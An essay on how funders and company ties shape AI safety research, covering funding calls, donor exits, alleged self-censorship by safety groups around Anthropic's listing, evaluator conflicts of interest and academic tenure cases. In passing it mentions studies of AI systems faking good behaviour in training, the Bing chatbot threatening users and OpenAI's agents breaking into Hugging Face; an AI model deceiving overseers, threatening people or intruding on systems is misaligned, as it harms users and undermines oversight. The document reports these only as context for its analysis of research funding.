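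Yet 12 percent of the industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of those with other funding and 2 percent of those with none. This may be because companies choose better researchers or provide more computing power. Whatever the reason, if universities hire people whose work is highly cited, company funding could influence the field long after a grant ends, as in Holman and Bruner's model.

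Neither study classified papers by safety question, so the studies show how companies could influence the agenda but not that companies have done so. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company. If researchers stopped writing about misinformation after joining, that would be much better evidence of company influence than a difference between companies and universities.

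### What a call for proposals does

A philanthropic funder can set an agenda openly by publishing a list of research areas. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for research in 21 areas. It starred eight favourites, including experiments on whether AI systems fake good behaviour during training. It set a high bar for three others and discouraged applications in them, including work on entirely new approaches to aligning AI far more capable than people. Open Philanthropy gave priority to the 21 areas but expected to fund some work outside them.

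All 21 topics on Open Philanthropy's list concern the technical problem of understanding and controlling AI systems, and none is about what AI products do to patients, borrowers or lonely teenagers. Open Philanthropy said that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew and was not meant to identify the most important questions. A researcher who needs a grant still has good reason to propose a starred topic.

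In *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), Braun, a safety researcher, complains that job and funding incentives discourage ambitious research. One commenter partly disagrees, arguing that an ambitious programme to decipher the inner workings of AI models probably harmed the field by drawing people away from more useful work. A high bar for ambitious projects may therefore reflect good judgement, but applicants will respond to it even if the judgement is wrong.

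Other funders' calls also reflect their interests. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The company had recently released two such models. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer, and specified what it would not fund.

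Funding calls can also fill gaps. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites people to start organisations that address problems "that no one owns". Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes another Coefficient Giving call, worth $10 million to $30 million, for research and policy work on how AI affects health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. Even $30 million is less than 3 percent of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2026.

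### Good Ventures' exits and a donor's reputation

Funders can also drop topics. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding a handful of causes that made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grants, and to stay out of new ones for the time being. Open Philanthropy, which advised Good Ventures on its grants, apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise. Its staff had wanted to explore research on digital minds (whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally), but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it.

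Moskovitz said he considered the abandoned causes valuable but lacked the energy and attention to defend them all. He worried that research on digital minds would lead people to think AI safety was about conscious machines, as in the *Terminator* films. He thought "PR risk" described his reasons too narrowly, and he hoped other donors would take over.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in late 2024 that the donor's concern for reputation influenced much more than the announced exits. He was not a neutral observer, because Open Philanthropy had earlier cut funding for some of his organisation's projects. He reasoned that because Open Philanthropy's staff could not keep disagreeing with their main donor, their estimates of a grant's value would be least reliable where Good Ventures had strong views about its own reputation. He thought this had reduced funding for right-of-centre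 AI policy groups, and that publicly criticising the donor could hurt an applicant's chances.

A member of Open Philanthropy's AI policy team replied that the team lacked promising right-of-centre projects, not money. It had looked for such projects for years, had millions of dollars available for them and regularly recommended them to other donors. But the staff member conceded that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy.

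Both accounts could be true. If people hear that the largest donor avoids right-of-centre work, fewer will start groups to do it, and the donor will truthfully report a shortage of applicants.

They also disagreed about Good Ventures' share of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Habryka put it at about 95 percent, which the staff member denied. Coefficient Giving's later figures imply that other donors gave roughly $100 million in 2024. If Good Ventures gave about $600 million, as Habryka estimated, its share was about 86 percent. Habryka's 95 percent could still be right by his definition, which excludes money that the other donors would have given anyway. On either estimate, one couple could decide whether a topic got most of the available money.

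In October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was willing to fund research on digital minds again and to consider more right-of-centre policy work.

### Demanding evidence before regulating

The choice of questions can also affect the law, because some politicians and researchers want strong evidence of harm before governments restrict AI. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that the existing evidence is a biased sample of the risks. Companies decide what to reveal. For example, after the Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to reproduce in a laboratory, and there is no data on kinds of disaster that have never happened.

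A government that acts only on well-documented risks will neglect the others, and a company that controls the data on a risk can delay regulation by not studying it. Casper and colleagues point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. They caution against assuming the same motive in everyone who wants more evidence about AI, but they object that one prominent appeal did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had company ties.

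Their solution depends on distinguishing substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, such as by banning a use. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models, document risks and report incidents. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce incident reporting, because the reports would supply the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues answer the objection that such records could lead to stricter laws by saying that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers.

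This is a good argument for process rules, but it doesn't show that governments underestimate the risks of AI overall. Bias can also make the risks look larger. Funders who fear a catastrophe pay many people to look for signs of one, and may collect more evidence of catastrophic risk than a neutral funder would. Process rules also let companies set part of the agenda. If the law requires a risk assessment without specifying the risks, the company decides which ones to assess.

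### Expertise, cost and sincere belief

The concentration on alignment and testing has reasonable explanations. Companies have their models first, so it makes sense for them to do most of the testing before release. Coefficient Giving says it is spending faster because AI that transforms the world may arrive within a few years. Someone who thinks such AI could escape human control will value a study of how to prevent that more than a study of bad financial advice. Strauss and colleagues themselves attribute the companies' priorities partly to this concern about catastrophe and partly to commercial incentives.

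Time and money matter too. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 experts in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about research with human participants, such as experiments on how chatbots affect their users. Experts of every kind valued such research more than they practised it. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated lack of time as the greatest obstacle (2.6), followed by lack of funding (2.3) and difficulty finding participants (1.8).

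One interviewee could not carry out a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI after losing a major grant. Another estimated that computational research costs less than $1,000 per paper, so the same money could pay for at least 300 papers. These are individual estimates and may leave out salaries, but a difference that large could explain much of the shortage of research on users even if no funder feared the results.

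Preferences about methods also contribute. Technical researchers and sociotechnical researchers, who study AI in its social setting, largely agreed about how serious four risks were, but the technical researchers placed less value on studying them with human participants. Some junior researchers said their supervisors had discouraged such work. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference, and people who already cared about research with human participants were probably more likely to agree to an interview, so the findings may exaggerate demand for such research.

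### Questions that may be undone

The following questions may be neglected, because each has some sign of a gap besides getting less money than alignment. Lower funding alone doesn't show neglect, since nobody can say what the correct share would be.

| Question | Sign of a gap | What would count against neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Do people become dependent on companion chatbots? | No papers on it among the 9,439 | Many good studies since March 2025 |
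| Do safety filters work in products that other businesses build on a company's model? | Only four papers on moderation and filtering | Little interest from researchers who can get the data |
| Do errors by AI systems harm hospital patients? | Nine company papers on medical settings | Many studies from hospitals and institutions outside the sample |
| Could AI systems have interests that matter morally? | Good Ventures declined to fund it in 2024 | Few good proposals since it changed its mind |

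The research gap on chatbots may already be closing. Bo and colleagues cite several large experiments from 2025 and 2026 on emotional reliance on AI and on chatbots that flatter their users. The question about safety filters is a stronger candidate for such a gap, because the companies hold most of the relevant records and could be sued over what they contain.

To show that a funder's stake caused the neglect, critics would need examples of rejected proposals or refused data requests, and evidence that funders without money in AI support the same work more often. Coefficient Giving could help by publishing how many applications it receives and approves on each topic. A low approval rate for good proposals on one topic would suggest that the funder was limiting work on that topic. A lack of applications would be harder to interpret, because researchers may not apply for money they don't expect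 to get.

Research on digital minds is the best test of whether the main donor's choices affect what gets studied, because that donor closed the topic to funding in 2024 and reopened it in 2025, while other donors remained free to fund it. If research stalled in between and then recovered, the donor's decision probably mattered, but if it grew at the same pace throughout, other donors had filled the gap.

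## Whether AI safety researchers hold back criticism of their funders

A researcher's decision not to criticise a donor may leave no evidence, whereas grantees find out when a donor drops a topic, as Good Ventures' grantees did in 2024. The suspicion that AI safety researchers hold back criticism mostly concerns Anthropic. Some of the field's donors have invested in the company or work there, and its stock market listing in November 2026 could give them much more to donate.

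### Money tied to Anthropic's shares

Gyges (2026) writes in the newsletter article *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the main funders of Coefficient Giving are investors in Anthropic. Gyges is a critic who doubts METR's independence, and a past investment does not show how large a stake a donor still holds. Bak-Coleman expected to hear that some billionaires had moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and linked to a Forbes article about a couple giving away a Facebook fortune, evidently Tuna and Moskovitz. Such a transfer stops donors from profiting personally, but the charity still has more to give away when Anthropic's shares rise, so its grantees still have an interest in the price.

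Employees of AI companies also donate to safety organizations, and they provided 38 percent of Transluce's revenue in 2025. METR refuses donations from employees of the leading companies, but it was once less strict. In an undated appeal for donations, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* said that METR was open to gifts from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding. The post conceded that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

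The largest sums are still to come. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, an Associated Press story, reports that Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and closer to $1 trillion nine days later. The value of the company's own pledge therefore fell from about $88 billion to about $50 billion. Much of that may go to causes other than AI, but just 2 percent of the $50 billion would roughly match what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026.

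A safety group that hopes for some of this money has a reason to avoid offending Anthropic's staff before any of them has given it a dollar. One employee who had pledged half of their shares to charity conceded online that having pledged money whose value depended on Anthropic's success was a source of bias. The employee thought their own shares added little to that bias, because colleagues who together had far more money would support similar causes anyway. This suggests that a group that lost favour with one of these donors might lose it with many, though it may be reassuring about the employee's own motives.

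### Evaluators' ties and their replies

In an essay of 28 November 2026, Bak-Coleman writes that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and fund charities, charities that help to start evaluators, and staff who move among the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the standards group Guidelight and previously worked for OpenAI and for two organisations in the effective altruism network, a research centre and a philanthropic adviser.

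Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, the charity were called "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluator "Cleaner Futures". The comparison is fair on public trust but fits the donors' motives less well, because some of them pay for evaluations out of fear of what AI could do. A map of ties also cannot show that any evaluator softened a finding. Bak-Coleman says his point is about the structure and whether the public can accept it as independent, rather than about anyone's intentions.

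Some people involved in the forum answered Bak-Coleman by pointing to its standard, AEF-1. He replied in December that the standard lets evaluators' donors hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them. He also found a case involving two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic. In November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside OpenAI. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still has it, and Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

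METR investigated the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports METR's reply that he joined after the investigation ended and that METR takes no money from the leading companies. AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that the research community had always been small and close-knit, and that people from the companies are well suited to judge what models can do.

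The field's small size explains these ties, but even the best-qualified reviewer available can be reluctant to embarrass a friend. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a company could not audit it.

Gyges also tries to trace METR's money back to Anthropic's investors. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone knew where the money would end up, but admits to having no proof. METR's need for access is easier to establish. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and said that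 evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. But as Gyges points out, a METR evaluator who owns no shares still knows that Anthropic can end the arrangement.

### The groups that did not sign

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics of the company published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'*. About 430 people had signed by the following evening, according to Frank (2026) in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*.

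Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS, said that month that some safety groups privately backed the statement but feared that signing it would hurt their relationships or funding. He did not name the groups.

This is the most direct allegation of self-censorship in the field. If it is accurate, it rules out the usual innocent explanation, that the silent groups had nothing critical to say. It resembles the privately expressed but unpursued grievances that Bachrach and Baratz wanted investigators to look for. An organiser who asks groups to sign is well placed to hear why they refuse.

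But the claim is second-hand, and it combines two fears that have different consequences. A group that worries about a friendship at Anthropic is not necessarily worried about a grant. Hendrycks also had an interest in the explanation, since an organiser would rather report that people were afraid to sign than that they found the text unconvincing. The groups, in turn, may have offered it as a polite way to turn down a colleague. Hendrycks's discretion is understandable, because naming the groups would expose them to whatever they feared, but it means that nobody else can ask them. A journalist who promised to withhold the names could read the messages and report how many groups mentioned money.

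Even if the groups sincerely feared punishment, they could have been wrong. Hendrycks's claim is about what they expected, and it is not evidence that any donor has punished a critic or would do so.

### The dispute over "Democratising Risk"

In 2021 Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published "Democratising Risk", a critique of how scholars study existential risks, the threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They reported that some colleagues had tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending important funders. Senior scholars had told them privately that people who criticised central figures in effective altruism could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp said they did not know whether the fear was justified.

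A commenter who was about to start a job at Open Philanthropy did not think the funder retaliated against critics. It had kept supporting the Oxford institute, which employed dozens of researchers, and the commenter found it inconceivable that one paper would end that support. Open Philanthropy's public database listed no grants to the Cambridge centre, so it had no funding there to cut. The commenter also reasoned that some staff at the dozens of AI organisations it had funded must have disagreed with it in print. The commenter had spent a lot of time looking for clear proof of retaliation and had found none.

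Continued grants to the Oxford institute are good evidence that Open Philanthropy did not punish whole institutions for what one member wrote. They are weaker evidence about individuals, because a funder can keep supporting an institute and still pass over a critic who applies alone. The lack of grants to Cambridge is also ambiguous. The commenter did not know the reason, which could be anything from a difference of outlook to a shortage of suitable projects. And if most people avoided provoking retaliation, as Friedrich's officials did, there would be little retaliation to document.

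One of the pair replied that they had also seen no convincing evidence against Open Philanthropy, and that their experience with its staff suggested the opposite. Their complaint was that some people between the funder and junior researchers believed in the danger, had influence over the junior researchers' money and jobs, and had acted on that belief. Junior researchers might therefore act as if the funder would behave badly even when it behaved well.

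This is a plausible example of what Bachrach and Baratz called misanticipated reactions, where the donor's tolerance helps only if people believe in it. But the evidence is thin. Cremer and Kemp kept their colleagues anonymous, and some reviewers had objected that the paper lacked rigour, which is a proper reason to advise against publishing. Cremer and Kemp suspected that these comments were really about friendship and loyalty to the community, but outsiders cannot tell whether they were right, and the paper came out anyway.

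### Critics who spoke up

Several safety organisations or their leaders signed the attack on Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the centre had signed. The heads of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Life Institute, the French Center for AI Security and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, signed too. So did Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had written about companies' control over the evidence on AI risks.

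These names show that some people in the field are not too frightened to criticise Anthropic. They are weaker evidence about the groups that did not sign, because the people with the least to lose are the most likely to sign first. Many signatories are established professors in other fields, and others lead campaigns for a pause in AI development, which Anthropic's shareholders were never likely to fund.

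Three less obvious names are more informative:

- Geoffrey Irving is a co-founder and the chief scientist of Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. If Gyges is right about who funds Coefficient Giving, Irving criticised a company in which his organisation's ultimate donors had invested. But a person who already has $160 million can afford more candour than an applicant.
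- Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face. A month earlier, Anthropic had said that it was in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluating its models. The prospect of access did not keep Wolf quiet, though Hugging Face is a business and does not depend on grants.
- Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, is one of the donors METR thanks on its website. An evaluator that wanted to please Ralston would have no reason to spare Anthropic.

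METR has also contradicted Anthropic in public. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk from AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An evaluator that wrote only what its host wanted would have left that out. However, the disagreement was limited, and it doesn't show what METR would do if it thought the risk was high and expected to lose its access for saying so.

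Former insiders have been harsher. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Adler co-founded Guidelight, and Bak-Coleman uses Guidelight's chief executive as an example of the revolving door, so a career within this network evidently does not guarantee silence about Anthropic. But Adler's former employer is Anthropic's main rival. Jacob Coxon did work at Anthropic. He resigned in September 2026 over its approach to safety and spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day of the listing.

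In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) thinks Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars. Alexander also cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Both men put their beliefs ahead of money, but they voiced their criticism as they left or afterwards, so speaking candidly could still harm those who stay. A better contract could remove a promise not to disparage a company, but not a researcher's private guess about how a donor would react to criticism.

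Alexander mainly disputes a different claim, made by some commentators, that AI companies invented or inflated the danger of AI to promote their products or to get regulations that hurt competitors. Alexander replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties, more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. Seventy-two percent wanted safety research to get higher priority. Alexander adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was discussing the danger in 2013, before either Anthropic or OpenAI existed.

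The survey is good evidence that company money did not create the concern. It is weaker evidence that academics are "just as worried" as company staff, because Alexander does not compare the two groups' answers. He also counts Geoffrey Hinton among the unaffiliated experts, although Hinton worked at Google until 2023. More importantly, his argument leaves open whether researchers hold back criticism of their funders, because someone can believe that AI is dangerous without being willing to say that a particular donor's company is making it worse. For example, a researcher could say on television that the chance of extinction is 50 percent and still not mention Anthropic.

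### Other reasons for keeping quiet

A safety group could decline to sign the statement because it disagrees with it. The text singles out Anthropic, so someone who thinks all the leading companies are reckless but Anthropic is the least so would have good reason not to sign. Others might accept the charge that Anthropic has weakened its safety pledges but not the charge that it is trying to amass power. The unusual mix of signatories may also have put some people off. One signatory, Guillaume Verdon, founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible.

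None of the roughly 90 people listed on the statement's website gives METR, Transluce, Apollo Research or SecureBio as an affiliation. Evaluators like these have a further reason to hold back. An organisation that has to assess Anthropic next month would look less impartial if it declared the company unsafe today, just as a judge would if they signed a petition about a defendant. It may also want to keep its access to Anthropic's models and records. Outsiders cannot tell whether an evaluator is staying silent on principle or out of self-interest, and both may apply.

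Friendship probably silences some researchers who have no money at stake, since people in this field often share offices and houses with company staff and are sometimes married to them. Someone who talks to Anthropic's managers every week may also expect to achieve more in private than by joining a public attack. A person who cares about charity in general might even keep quiet to avoid lowering the price of shares that will pay for vaccines, rather than out of fear of losing their own funding.

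The reason matters in practice because more secure grants would free a group that fears for its funding to speak, but not one that fears losing access. A group that disagrees with the text is not censoring itself.

### Separating the explanations

An organisation that neither funds nor evaluates AI work could run an experiment to test whether staff at safety groups hold back criticism. It would show everyone the same short criticism of Anthropic and randomly assign each person one of four questions. The first asks, in confidence, whether they agree with the criticism. The second asks whether they would sign it publicly. The third asks whether they would sign it publicly if their group had three years of funding that no donor could withdraw. The fourth asks whether they would do so without the funding guarantee, but with three years of access to Anthropic's models that the company could not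 withdraw. A person's answer to each question would be expected to depend on their main reason for staying silent.

| Main reason for silence | Agrees in confidence | Signs as things stand | Signs with secure funding | Signs with secure access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with the text | No | No | No | No |
| Fear for funding | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Wish to keep access | Yes | No | No | Yes |
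| Friendship or tactics | Yes | No | No | No |

Suppose that 60 percent agree in confidence but only 35 percent would sign. If secure funding raised the share willing to sign to 50 percent, and secure access raised it only to 37 percent, fear of losing funding would account for 15 of the 25 points between private agreement and public support. A fifth version, about a company where the respondent knows nobody, could help separate loyalty to friends from doubts about tactics, because people who think public attacks never work would refuse to sign that one too.

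The main obstacle is the small size of the field. With 100 people answering each version, the margin of error on a difference between two versions would be about 14 percentage points, so even a 15-point effect would barely exceed it. Asking each person several versions would give more precise results, but respondents might adjust their answers to look consistent. Respondents would also have to imagine a guarantee they have never had and trust that nobody could identify them, which is hard when they all know one another.

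An experiment with real grants would be more convincing. A donor without shares in AI companies could randomly assign equally good applicants to receive either three years of funding that nobody could withdraw or the same amount in yearly grants that need renewal. Researchers who did not know which applicants had received which kind of grant could then count how often each criticised AI companies and their investors by name. If those with secure funding were no more critical than the others, fear of losing funding would be a poor explanation for the field's silence, regardless of what people had told Hendrycks.

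## Tenure and secure employment

Tenure, a permanent academic post that a university can end only for serious reasons, is supposed to protect a researcher for a whole career, while a grant that nobody can withdraw does so for a few years. The standard case for tenure is the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, which the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) drew up with an association of colleges.

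The 1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure argues that society benefits when researchers search freely for the truth and publish what they find. A researcher whom the university can dismiss for a finding has a reason to hide it. The statement adds that economic security attracts able people to the profession. It therefore limits probation to seven years. After that, a university may dismiss someone only for adequate cause, following written charges and a hearing, or in a genuine financial emergency.

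Fame protects researchers less well than such rules do. Bertrand Russell was one of the best-known intellectuals of his time, but Trinity College, Cambridge, dismissed him in 1916 for opposing government war policy. The example comes from *The Olivieri Report* (2001), an inquiry for the Canadian Association of University Teachers into a dispute over a drug trial in Toronto.

Tenure protects the post and usually the salary, though some American medical schools guarantee only part of the pay. If the chemist in the packaging example had tenure, the university could not fire them for reporting contaminants. But tenure would not require the company to renew its grant, and the two team members whose salaries depend on grants could still lose their jobs. The chemist's students might still want to work for packaging companies, and the company could still refuse to supply samples or data.

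### Nancy Olivieri and Apotex

In the early 1990s Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children and a professor at the University of Toronto, was studying deferiprone, a drug for people with thalassemia. These patients need regular transfusions, which overload their organs with iron. The standard treatment for the overload required burdensome infusions under the skin, but patients could take deferiprone by mouth. Canada's Medical Research Council turned down Olivieri's application for a larger trial, and its reviewers suggested a programme for joint work with industry. The drug company Apotex agreed to sponsor the research.

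The 1993 contract for one trial let Apotex block publication until a year after the trial ended, which university policy allowed at the time. The 1995 contract for a second, longer-running trial had no confidentiality clause.

Early in 1996 Olivieri concluded from the second trial that the drug was losing its effect in some patients. Apotex disagreed, but the chair of the hospital's ethics board told her to inform the patients. She submitted revised consent forms on 20 May, and four days later Apotex stopped both trials and threatened legal action if she told anyone about the risk. In February 1997 she identified a second danger, that the drug might worsen scarring of the liver. Despite further threats she told her patients and the regulators, and in August 1998 she published her findings in *The New England Journal of Medicine*.

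CAUT's inquiry found that Apotex had no contractual basis for its threats about the second trial's data, though nobody seems to have realized this at the time. Olivieri had a good contract for the data that mattered most, but it did not help her.

According to the inquiry, neither the hospital nor the university supported Nancy Olivieri effectively until early 1999. A doctors' mutual defence organisation paid for her lawyers, whose main task was to limit her legal risk. She withdrew a conference paper on their advice, but resubmitted it when she learned that her fellow investigator, Gideon Koren, and an Apotex employee were presenting favourable results from the same trials.

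Meanwhile the university was hoping for the largest donation in its history. It had been talking to Apotex since 1991, and in spring 1998 they agreed in principle on C$20 million for the university and C$10 million for its teaching hospitals, mainly to help build a C$92 million research centre. They suspended the talks after the dispute became public and later resumed them. In 1999 the university's president, Robert Prichard, wrote to the prime minister at Apotex's request about drug patent rules the company opposed, and then apologised. Apotex withdrew from the agreement and eventually gave between C$5 million and C$10 million.

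In January 1999 the hospital removed Olivieri as director of her programme without a hearing, and ordered her and three colleagues who had supported her not to discuss their concerns in public. Within three weeks Prichard brokered an agreement that restored her authority, lifted the gag orders and committed the hospital to supporting her financially if Apotex sued.

Apotex described the dispute as a scientific disagreement and later accused Olivieri of breaking the trial's protocol. The university considered the matter mainly the hospital's responsibility. The hospital commissioned a review by Arnold Naimark, which largely cleared the hospital and found that Olivieri had failed to report the second risk to the ethics board. CAUT's inquiry concluded that she had no such duty, because Apotex had already ended the trials, and that Naimark had relied on false testimony from Koren. Koren had received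 more research money from Apotex after the trials ended, and later admitted sending anonymous letters that disparaged Olivieri and her supporters.

Neither inquiry was neutral. CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, reported that CAUT had helped to fund Olivieri's battles. The hospital, the university and Apotex all declined to take part in CAUT's inquiry, and Olivieri and her supporters had not taken part in Naimark's. A 2002 editorial in CMAJ argued that a disinterested third party should have investigated.

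CAUT's inquiry is still a good source for the contracts, letters and dates, because it had hundreds of original documents, but the motives are less clear. The university had a reason to avoid a fight with Apotex, but this does not prove that the donation explains its inaction. The hospital's foundation decided against taking a share of the gift and cited the controversy as a reason. Hospital managers had been arguing with Olivieri about resources before Apotex stopped the trials, which may partly explain why they removed her.

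Olivieri remained a professor and published her findings, as defenders of secure posts would hope, but Apotex could stop her trials without touching her job, and the hospital could take away her programme. Clinical professors at many Canadian universities had no effective way to contest such decisions by their hospitals. Even a good grievance procedure would not have paid for lawyers to fight the sponsor. Researchers need an employer willing to defend them, and an employer seeking a donation from the sponsor may be reluctant to do so.

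### David Healy's withdrawn offer

David Healy, a psychiatrist at the University of Wales, had less protection because he had not yet started his new job. According to Healy's own account, *One Side of the Background to an Academic Freedom Dispute*, Toronto's Centre for Addiction and Mental Health first approached him in late 1998 and interviewed him in 1999. In 2000 the centre, a teaching hospital of the University of Toronto, offered him a professorship and the directorship of a clinic. He lectured there on 30 November 2000, and a week later the centre withdrew the offer by email.

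Healy believes that fluoxetine (Prozac) and similar antidepressants help some people greatly but make others intensely suicidal. CMAJ reported that Prozac's manufacturer, Eli Lilly, had given more than C$1.5 million to the centre's fundraising drive and had recently paid for C$1.3 million of research there.

The centre's head, Paul Garfinkel, denied that Lilly's money had anything to do with the decision. He said Healy had expressed extreme and scientifically irresponsible views, which shocked so many future colleagues that Healy would not have had their respect. Garfinkel had neither attended the lecture nor heard a recording. Healy said he had held the same position on the drug since 1991. David Goldbloom, the centre's physician-in-chief, acknowledged that the centre had known Healy's views on the drug's dangers when it made the offer, but argued that those views had changed.

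Times Higher Education's *Rejected lecturer is suing Toronto* reports that administrators also said the lecture had confirmed earlier doubts about Healy. But emails that Times Higher Education obtained contained no sign of such doubts. The university's president denied that Lilly had applied any pressure. CAUT's leaders concede in *Academic Freedom in Jeopardy at Toronto* that the denial "may well be true" but still object to the withdrawal of a senior academic's contract.

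Lilly would not have needed to apply pressure if the centre had anticipated its reaction. Healy says that the company had earlier stopped funding the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, after he wrote an article on a similar subject. By Friedrich's rule of thumb, one such reprisal could influence many other institutions. But nobody has shown that it influenced the centre, and a hospital may sincerely decide that a candidate's science is bad. It would help to know whether the centre had ever dropped a candidate for equally unpopular views that did not threaten a donor.

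Healy sued the university and the centre for up to C$9.4 million. They settled in April 2002, and the university agreed to make him a visiting professor. CAUT's *A Complete Vindication for David Healy* celebrates the result, but a visiting professorship was much less than the job he had lost. Under the AAUP's rules, a tenured professor who gave the same lecture would have been entitled to written charges and a hearing before dismissal.

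Healy's would-be colleagues kept quiet, though 27 scientists from around the world defended him publicly. GMWatch's *Under siege in the ivory tower* reports that several of these colleagues privately told *The Globe and Mail* that they could lose the research funding on which their careers depended if they spoke up. Any who had tenure were protected from dismissal, but they feared losing their grants.

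### What researchers do once they are secure

The largest study of research before and after tenure is *Tenure and research trajectories* by Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2025). They followed 12,611 American academics in 15 fields who received tenure between 2012 and 2015, comparing the five years before with the five years after. On average, researchers published more each year until just before tenure. Afterwards their output held steady in laboratory fields such as chemistry but fell in others, including economics and sociology.

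About two-thirds of researchers took up at least one new topic after tenure and about a third abandoned an old one, but nearly all continued some of their earlier work. Their papers became more novel, citing more unusual combinations of earlier research, but a smaller share ranked among the most cited 5 percent in their field. This is roughly what defenders of tenure would expect if secure researchers take more risks.

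However, unlike publication rates, novelty showed no obvious break at tenure, so its rise may be partly due to age or experience. Tripodi and colleagues describe the link between tenure and novelty as a correlation. They also did not measure whether anyone criticised a funder. Novelty does not indicate this, because a paper can combine unusual sources and still please its sponsor, and a routine test of contaminants in recycled plastic can anger one.

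The steady output in laboratory fields may also reflect a continuing need for research funding, which tenure does not guarantee. These fields rely more on grants and large teams, so a tenured chemist still has to win money to pay other people. Another possible explanation is that laboratory scientists enjoy running a productive group.

Long-term funding of people rather than projects comes closer to protecting the laboratory as well as the salary. *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compared biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity that tolerates early failure and lets scientists change direction, with similarly accomplished biologists who relied on shorter, more closely specified NIH grants. It estimated that the institute's support increased the number of papers by 39 percent and the number among the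 most cited 1 percent by 96 percent. The institute's scientists also published more papers that did unusually badly by their own standards.

Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for differences between the two groups, but the institute chooses people it expects to excel and gives them generous budgets as well as time. The study is therefore good evidence for the whole package but weaker evidence for security alone. It also measured productivity and exploration, not researchers' willingness to offend their funders.

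The most direct comparison of tenured and untenured staff comes from a survey of psychology professors by Clark and colleagues. Tenured professors reported as much self-censorship as untenured ones, and as much fear of the consequences, even of being fired. Tenure does not prevent online attacks or ostracism, the risks that the professors rated highest. But the survey was about controversial opinions rather than funders.

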